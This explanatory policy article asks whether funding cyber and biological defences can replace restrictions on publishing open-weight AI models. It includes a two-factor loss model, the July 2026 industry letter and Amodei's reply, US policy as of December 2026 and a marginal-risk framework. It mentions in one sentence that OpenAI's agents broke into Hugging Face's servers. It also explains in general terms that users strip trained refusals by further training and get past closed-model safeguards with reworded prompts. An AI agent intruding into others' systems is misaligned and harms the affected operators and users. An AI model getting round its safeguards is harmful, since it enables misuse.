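# Defensive investment as an alternative to restricting open-weight AI models

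## Open-weight release, restrictions and defences

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governments have considered rules on publishing the most capable models because people who want to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon could download them too. Some advocates of open release argue that society should instead fund biosecurity, cyber defence and a general capacity to cope with attacks, and that enough of this spending makes restrictions on release unnecessary. Whether this "substitution claim" holds depends partly on how open-weight models differ from closed ones, and partly on what restrictions and defences can each do.

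### What weights are, and what people do with them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Developers set them by training the model, which means running it on huge quantities of examples and adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts. The trained weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

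Most people never handle a model's weights. When they use ChatGPT or Claude, they send a request to the company's servers and get an answer back, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. These models are closed, whereas the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July. Independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the best US models. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach licences that limit what users may do.

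A user who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a private machine or rented servers, and can also modify it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reported on open weights in 2024 under an executive order, lists the usual methods in its report's *Background* chapter. Fine-tuning means further training on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original training set. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

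Any restriction on open weights has to be weighed against their benefits. Researchers can study an open model directly rather than through a company's interface. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier. A hospital or a bank can use an open model without sending its records to anyone. Prices also fall, because any firm with servers can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* credits this effect for much of the popularity of Chinese models. Open weights also spread power more widely. If only a handful of companies held capable models, everyone else would depend on their terms, especially communities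 that could never afford to train a model.

Open-weight models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models to help investigate. Safeguards on advanced closed models had blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

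### Why publication is different from access

**Nobody can recall published weights.** Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this for copies users have already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

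Hosting sites can take files down, which stops many casual users but does little to stop determined ones, since anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to whom a government could send a takedown order. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model, but cannot make anyone install it. NTIA notes, however, that very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so legal orders are more effective against them than against a model that fits on a laptop.

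**Nobody can monitor the use of open-weight models centrally.** Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could find those accounts, ban them and report them because every request passed through its own systems. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no log with the developer. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes a partial exception where a cloud company hosts the open model and keeps its own records. Without central monitoring, researchers struggle to find out how people use open models, so an absence of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

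**Users can remove the built-in safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. The filters are separate software, so anyone who runs the model privately can leave them off. The refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can undo them, because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Thousands of versions with the refusals removed are already in circulation. Users also find wordings that get past the safeguards on closed models, but the developers of those models can respond by patching the model or closing the account.

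Some developers try to build longer-lasting safeguards by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. They expect that a user can undo any safeguard with enough further training, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive.

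### Release restrictions, from mild to strict

A release restriction is any rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing a model's weights. A company's voluntary decision to hold a model back is not a release restriction, although many examples of how such rules might work come from voluntary practice.

The mildest release restriction is a disclosure rule, which lets the developer publish a model but requires it to tell a regulator or the public certain things about the model. The EU's AI Act imposes transparency duties on general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules on training data. Rules like these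 also apply to closed models, but they count as release restrictions where publication depends on meeting them.

Mandatory testing goes further by requiring the developer to check for dangerous capabilities before publishing. A useful test of an open-weight model has to include altered versions, because attackers will alter it. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released gpt-oss. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged itself by its own framework with no outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory safety testing for any sufficiently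 capable model, open or closed, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. However, a duty to test can stop a release only if it comes with a pass mark and some consequence for failing.

Safety testing can delay a release, as it did when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more tests. A rule could require a fixed waiting period, or a staged release to progressively larger groups, so that problems have time to surface while the developer can still change its mind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered version that defers release wherever developers cannot yet show that it is safe. The Manhattan Institute proposes testing and a release schedule in order to get more models published. US companies would receive some protection from antitrust law in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

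Under hosted-only access, the public can use the model but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can still monitor use and withdraw the model, but users lose most of what people value in open weights, above all privacy and independence from the developer. A less restrictive variant gives vetted researchers the weights while everyone else uses the hosted service.

Licensing requires a publisher to get an authority's permission before releasing weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers aircraft type certification, staged approval of medicines and accident-prevention rules for nuclear plants as templates. In the United States, the First Amendment may stand in the way, because a requirement to get permission before speaking is constitutionally suspect. The same paper concludes that the amendment probably does not cover weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First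 Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would write speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export certain AI technologies, including model weights. The proposal is an export control rather than a general safety rule. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that a model can fall under the draft if its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, if it has two trillion parameters, or if it is among the world's leading models. Access through APIs, websites and apps would stay outside the controls, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

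The Chinese case also shows that the order from mild to strict is only approximate. The ministries have proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, which would burden a publisher less than a six-month delay. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register while the draft is pending. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

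Prohibition is the strictest option, since it forbids publication and offers no route to permission. The Chinese draft would ban the export of 14 technologies outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among them large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as services. Few in the US industry support prohibition. More than 70 companies signed a letter against it in July 2026, and Anthropic, which did not sign, has also opposed blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported.

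American debate often conflates these issues with proposals to ban Chinese models. A ban on using foreign models restricts users in the country that passes it, but not the publisher. If the US government forbade American firms to run Kimi K3, Moonshot's files would stay online for everyone else, including any attacker willing to ignore the ban. The arguments for and against such a ban are also different. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes one on the grounds that it would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares it with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. These arguments about trade have little bearing on whether publishing a dangerous model is wise.

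### Defensive investment

Defensive investment is spending that makes attacks less likely or less damaging, whatever tools the attacker uses. A company with good backups can rebuild its systems whether the attacker wrote the malicious code by hand or had a model write it, and quarantine slows a natural outbreak as well as a deliberate one. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not count, because it protects only against misuse of that model.

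Defences act at different points in an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. The table below takes its examples from that report but gives detection a separate row, because many later responses cannot begin until somebody notices the attack.

| Where the defence acts | Cyber example | Biological example |
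|---|---|---|
| Preventing the attack | Multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password alone does not open an account | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers can catch dangerous sequences before making them |
| Detecting it | Software that flags unusual activity on a network | Early-detection networks that identify a biological agent during an attack or outbreak |
| Limiting the damage | Dividing a network into segments, so that staff can isolate the infected part | Contact tracing and quarantine |
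| Recovering | Offline backups, from which a victim can rebuild without paying a ransom | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment |

The rows overlap. A vaccine stockpile speeds recovery, but it also limits the damage if health workers can distribute it early. Defences in one row cannot easily replace those in another. For example, screening DNA orders does nothing once a pathogen is spreading, and a stockpile helps only against diseases that its contents can treat or prevent.

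### The offence-defence balance

How much protection a given sum buys depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much money and effort a successful attack takes compared with preventing or absorbing it. Bicycle theft is a simple example (the prices here are invented). Bolt cutters get through a $20 cable lock in seconds, so the balance favours the thief. A $60 hardened lock takes ten noisy minutes to saw through, so most thieves give up and the balance favours the owner. If a shop then starts selling a cheap cordless grinder that cuts the hardened lock in under a minute, the balance swings back to the thief, even though owners are as careful as before.

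The town could restrict the sale of grinders, but builders need them. It could also pay for stronger locks and guarded parking, which prevent thefts, or for insurance, which covers the losses. These defences have drawbacks too. A thief can use one grinder on hundreds of bicycles, while every owner needs a new lock, and the thief can start on the day the grinder goes on sale. In this example, the substitution claim is that with enough money for locks, parking and insurance, the town would not need to restrict grinders.

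Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI tool for the same task. A model that finds flaws in software can help maintainers repair them and intruders exploit them. Which side gains more depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the repair takes to reach the affected machines.

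## The case that defences make restrictions unnecessary

The substitution claim takes one sentence to state, but a full argument for it needs six premises.

1. Publishing a model's weights adds little risk, because attackers can already use older models and other technology. In other words, the marginal risk is low.
2. Release restrictions are costly and they leak. Honest users lose a useful tool, while determined attackers find a capable model elsewhere.
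3. Defences work whatever tool the attacker used.
4. Defences can be ready before attackers learn to exploit a newly published model.
5. Open-weight models help defenders, so restricting them would weaken the defences.
6. Somebody will pay for the defences.

If publishing a model added no risk, there would be no reason to restrict it. The case for relying on defences matters when a release adds some risk and its supporters still want to go ahead. They then need to show that a restriction would achieve little relative to its drawbacks, and that the defences will be strong enough, ready in time and properly funded.

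### Costs, leaks and timing

The prices American companies pay for AI give a rough idea of what restrictions could cost. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that US models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text used for billing. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, 60% of American requests in August 2026 (measured in tokens) went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

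The price gap compares hosted services and leaves out the cost of running a model on one's own servers. OpenRouter's records exclude both companies that run a downloaded model privately and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share of open models could be higher or lower. Both figures also reflect what Americans would lose if they had to give up Chinese models altogether, and a rule that delayed one dangerous release by six months would probably cause a much smaller loss.

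Restrictions have gaps because a government can only bind publishers within its reach. No American release rule would have stopped Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, from publishing Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House select committee on China, points out that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products. Tracing those copies is much harder than finding telecoms equipment. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An incomplete restriction may therefore still prevent some harm, but whether it is justified depends on whether that benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

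The premise that defences can be ready in time looks weaker than it did a year ago, at least for cyberattacks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits without human help. The developer, which competes with Zhipu, judged the model about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been withheld from the public as too dangerous five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separately rated Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but that rating compares it only with other open-weight models. If the developer is right, defenders who began work when they first heard of Mythos Preview had about five months to prepare.

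The committees also cite a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This shows that attackers use open models, but it does not prove that this attacker needed one.

### Three conclusions from the same premises

People who make this argument often conflate three conclusions. The strongest, the substitution claim, is that with enough defensive investment, no release restriction would do more good than harm. A more modest conclusion is that defences reduce the need for restrictions, so a government can restrict fewer models or restrict them for less time. Someone who believes this could still support licensing for a handful of the most dangerous models. The third is only that a government should fund defences now and turn to restrictions if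 the defences prove inadequate.

In the bicycle example, replacing restrictions with defences means the town never restricts grinders. Reducing the need for restrictions might mean it restricts only the most powerful ones. Trying defences first means it spends the money on locks this year, counts the thefts, and then decides whether to restrict grinders.

Trying defences first is less cautious than the bicycle example suggests, because model weights do not wear out. The town can stop the sale of grinders next year, and the number in circulation will slowly fall as old ones break. If defences against AI misuse turn out to be too weak, a government can restrict the next model, but copies of the model that exposed the weakness will stay in circulation. Trying defences first is therefore safest for models whose worst plausible misuse society could recover from.

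### A two-factor model

A small model shows when defences replace restrictions and when they only reduce the need for them. Let *L* be the loss that society should expect from a release if nobody restricts it and nobody builds defences. The unit can be anything convenient, such as billions of dollars. A restriction prevents a share *r* of the loss, and defences prevent a share *d*. With both in place, the expected loss is

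*L*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*).

With defences alone, the harm is *L*(1 − *d*). Adding the restriction reduces it by *r*(1 − *d*)*L*. The restriction is worth having if this reduction exceeds its cost, including everything that users lose by not having the weights.

Suppose that the restriction prevents 30% of the loss (*r* = 0.3) and costs 10. The table gives the saving for a small potential loss and a large one. All the numbers are invented.

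| Share of loss that defences prevent (*d*) | Restriction saves, if *L* = 100 | Restriction saves, if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 9 |

When *L* is 100, defences that prevent 70% of the loss make the restriction unnecessary, since it would cost 10 and save only 9. When *L* is 1,000, the restriction would still save 90 with the same defences, nine times its cost. It breaks even when *r*(1 − *d*)*L* equals 10, or *d* = 1 − 10/(0.3*L*), which means defences that prevent about 67% of the loss when *L* is 100 and about 97% when *L* is 1,000.

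In this model, defences always reduce the need for a restriction, because every increase in *d* shrinks the saving. Whether they make it unnecessary depends heavily on the size of the loss. Defences that stop most of the damage may be enough against a wave of online fraud, but they would have to stop nearly all the damage from something that could kill millions of people.

The main assumption is that *r* and *d* are independent, meaning that the restriction prevents 30% of the remaining loss however good the defences are, and the defences work equally well with or without the restriction. There are good reasons to doubt both parts of this assumption.

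Restrictions and defences may stop the same attackers. A release restriction mainly hinders attackers who lack the skill or money to get a capable model elsewhere, and basic measures such as multi-factor authentication also work best against unskilled attackers. If defences already stop everyone the restriction would have stopped, the restriction prevents no additional attacks, which would support the claim that defences can replace restrictions.

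A restriction could also improve the defences by giving people time to build them. Suppose a six-month delay lets software companies fix more flaws, raising *d* from 0.7 to 0.8. With *L* at 100, the expected loss falls from 30 to 14. The restriction now saves 16 instead of 9, which is more than it costs.

A restriction could also weaken the defences by keeping capable models away from defenders. If *d* falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the restriction only reduces the expected loss from 30 to 28. If *d* falls to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 35, and the restriction does harm even if it has no other drawbacks. Much of the public argument for open weights amounts to the claim that this is the realistic case.

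A simple average of *d* across threats can also be misleading, because it can be high even when defences against the largest threat are weak. Suppose that *L* is 100, with 20 from one threat and 80 from another, and that defences prevent 90% of the first loss and half of the second. The simple average of *d* is 0.7, a value that made the restriction unnecessary in the table. But the remaining loss is 2 plus 40, and a restriction that prevents 30% of this saves 12.6.

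The model leaves out the cost of the defences, but many of them would be worth buying anyway because they also stop attacks that involve no AI. A more serious gap is that the model treats *L* as known, although people disagree about it more than about anything else in the formula.

### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3, which cost a fraction as much as the best American models, made these disagreements public. Within days of its announcement, the press reported that US officials were considering limits on Chinese models, though reports differed on how strict the limits would be. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios story, described restrictions on government purchasing and official cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese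 AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, wrote that the administration was reportedly considering an outright ban to prevent a crippling cyber incident and protect the US lead.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it, and Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

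Most of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and that they prevent customers from being locked in to one supplier. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a published model and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

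The letter asks the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared training assets (datasets, tools and evaluation methods), and refrain from "premature restrictions". It does not ask for a biosecurity or cyber-defence budget. Cheaper computing might help a security start-up, but it would not provide a vaccine stockpile or replace a hospital's old software.

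The letter is therefore a poor guide to the substitution claim, although it is probably the best-known defence of open weights from the dispute. It argues at length that restrictions are costly and that open models help defenders, but it does not address whether defences will be ready in time or who will pay for them. The word "premature" also leaves room for restrictions later, so the letter fits the view that defences should come first at least as well as the view that they replace restrictions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, make a fuller argument that society should invest in resilience.

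Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies. The alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Nvidia argued that misuse risks are not unique to open systems, and that defenders who cannot run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines lose time when speed matters most. The best example for this argument is the break-in at Hugging Face, where closed models refused to analyse the attack logs and staff turned to open ones. But this shows only that the staff needed a capable model that would do the work. A closed model would have served as well if its developer had arranged in advance to let known defenders past the safeguards.

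Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply on 27 July. He rejected a ban on Chinese open-weight models and said that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one that a country trains in secret for its army.

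Amodei instead wanted the US to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on chip smuggling. He also wanted action against unauthorised industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Finally, he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

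Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and he expects attackers to have a strong advantage in biology. Both sides reject a ban and disagree mainly about the offence-defence balance. The signatories treat the defensive value of open models as a reason to avoid restrictions, while Amodei wants each model tested before anyone relies on that value.

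In the two-factor model, testing could make restrictions worthwhile where a blanket rule is not. Suppose that ten models are waiting for release, with *L* at 10 for nine of them and at 1,000 for the other. As before, a restriction prevents 30% of the loss and costs 10 per model, and defences prevent 70%. Restricting all ten costs 100 and saves about 98, slightly less than it costs. Restricting none forgoes a saving of 90 on the dangerous model. A test that identifies the dangerous model lets the government spend 10 to save 90. This only works if the test is accurate and failing it has consequences, and Amodei's reply does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails.

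Companies' positions match their commercial interests fairly well. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. OpenAI is an exception, because it signed a letter in favour of its cheaper rivals. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns.

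### US policy in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the US government has not restricted the publication of open weights. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

The US government's scheme for testing AI models leaves out open-weight models. An executive order in June allowed the government to access certain models in the 30 days before release, and on 4 August officials showed leading AI companies the framework for implementing the order. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities, and that developers submit them voluntarily.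 Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

Exempting open models from testing before release is close to the reverse of what their properties would suggest, because such tests matter most for models that nobody can recall afterwards. The exemption is easier to defend if American open models stay well behind the best closed ones, because a test would then find little that attackers could not already get. But the administration also wants American open models to catch up, and the better they get, the harder the exemption is to defend.

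Officials have talked about Chinese models more than they have acted against them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the rule as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

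The House committees' report of 20 November goes further but also stops short of a general ban. Its 12 recommendations include prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The report also calls for a competitive American alternative, better sharing of threat information, and stronger defences. The committees thus want both defences and restrictions, although the restrictions limit who may use a model and don't prevent its publication. Uren praises the idea of an American alternative but finds the report vague about the security risks to companies that use Chinese models. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees questioned, already treats all output from its models as untrusted.

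Congress has not passed a law on open weights either. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced on 1 September. It would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do more to restrict releases. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that developers of the most capable models would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review.

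Amodei's request on chips has come furthest of his three. On 16 November the administration issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. These measures could slow the training of future Chinese models, both open and closed, but they have no effect on weights already online.

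Safety checks on American developers remain voluntary. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September, including Nvidia and Meta, which both release open-weight models. On 3 December the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets a condition for publishing weights.

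The strongest reasons given in Washington for not restricting open weights have been price, competition and rivalry with China. The policy is therefore weak evidence for the substitution claim, since nobody made it depend on the country's defences. It may also change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act is preparing a stricter version, which she may advance without her Republican partner.

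## Marginal risk

The substitution claim's first premise is that publishing a model adds little to the existing danger. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing if every library has a book on the subject, however alarming the model's answers look on their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that open releases should be judged by how much they raise or lower a risk compared with the alternatives, such as closed models or older technology. A release can lower a risk if it helps defenders more than attackers.

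### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for making this comparison, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Its 25 authors included academics from Princeton and Stanford and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish and host open models. The steps are easiest to follow with an example, such as personalised scam emails.

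1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, a petty criminal with no technical training uses a model to write the emails.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals wrote scam emails long before open models, so the analyst needs to know how much damage they already did.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out many scams.
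4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open models might produce emails that get past the filters, or only more of the emails that filters already catch.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. They might, for instance, use models themselves to recognise scams.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adopt them.

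This procedure accounts for existing defences, which limit how much harm a new model can add today, and for any that people build in response, which limit how much it will add later. In the two-factor model, existing defences set the present value of *d*, the share of the loss that defences prevent, and new ones raise it.

Suppose a model would hypothetically add 100 units of loss if nobody defended against it. Current filters stop 70% of this loss, leaving 30, and better filters would stop 90%, leaving 10. An analyst who reports a marginal risk of 10 has assumed that somebody will pay for the better filters and finish them in time. The low figure then depends on defensive investment, so an advocate who cites it as a separate reason for openness is counting the same defences twice.

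Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to two kinds of misuse, the first of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But attackers already had good tools, including free ones, and defenders can run the same tools on their own code first. The paper also shows ChatGPT and Llama 2, an open model, spotting the same flaw. Programmers also have legitimate reasons to ask a model for flaws, so the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell them from attackers. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

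That judgement depended on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. If Zhipu's newest open model can build complete exploits without human help, as an American competitor reported in September 2026, the third assumption is in doubt. Applying the 2024 finding to current models would require a new analysis.

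The other case was faked sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. Open image models made them much easier to produce. A user can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people with no expertise can use it. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Restricting the underlying models was no longer feasible, since many already ran on an ordinary phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues favoured action against the adapted models and the distribution of the images.

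The framework can therefore count against an open model as well as for it. Kapoor and colleagues do not present it as a complete rule for deciding on releases, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only dangers already identified.

### Gaps in the earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse they had found in the literature. The table shows how many of the seven covered each step.

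| Step | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing defences | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ease of new defences | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Most of the studies described a threat clearly but covered the defences against it in much less detail. A study of biological weapons, for example, proposed legal liability and insurance as defences without evidence that either would work, and did not mention existing controls on buying raw materials.

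The only study to cover every step fully was about computer-generated child sexual abuse material, and it did find added harm. Such images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums studied, but most of them came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

The grades are weak evidence of the quality of the other six studies, because Kapoor and colleagues selected them for discussing openness and did not require them to compare open models with anything else. They concluded that these studies alone do not show that open models increase the risk to society.

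A study that finds no statistically significant increase in risk from open models has not shown that there is none, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 10% to 16%, and researchers test this with 50 people using the model and 50 without it. They should expect about eight successes in the first group and five in the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. About six times in seven, a trial of this size would find no statistically significant difference. The researchers would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

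To show that a model adds no risk, a study would have to be precise enough to rule out any increase large enough to matter. For an attack that could kill millions of people, even a tiny increase in risk matters, and no trial will be big enough to rule it out. Analysts then have to argue from the steps of the attack, for example by showing that the hardest step takes laboratory skill that the model cannot supply. Trials of biological uplift, covered in a later section, test parts of that argument.

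A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If the chance of a disaster were 5% each year, three years would still pass without one 86% of the time. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as an open question.

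With so little evidence, the burden of proof strongly affects which models developers release. They will release most models if advocates of a restriction have to show added risk, but few capable ones if developers have to show there is none, because proving a negative is so hard. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of the 2024 report that also adopted the marginal-risk approach, advised the government to gather evidence before restricting anything.

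### What to compare a model with

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, so even perfect data would not settle it. Suppose an attack succeeds 16% of the time with a new open model. The table compares this rate with three alternatives, again using invented figures.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Marginal risk | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 6 points | What attackers gain over the tools they had before AI |
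| A closed model with safeguards | 11% | 5 points | What attackers gain from open access rather than guarded access |
| Existing open models | 14% | 2 points | What blocking this one release would prevent |

All three figures are correct. An official deciding whether to block the release should use the smallest, because attackers who cannot get the new model will use the open models they already have. When deciding how much to spend on defences, officials need the largest or, preferably, the total success rate of 16%, because a successful attack does the same harm whether or not the attacker's ability is new.

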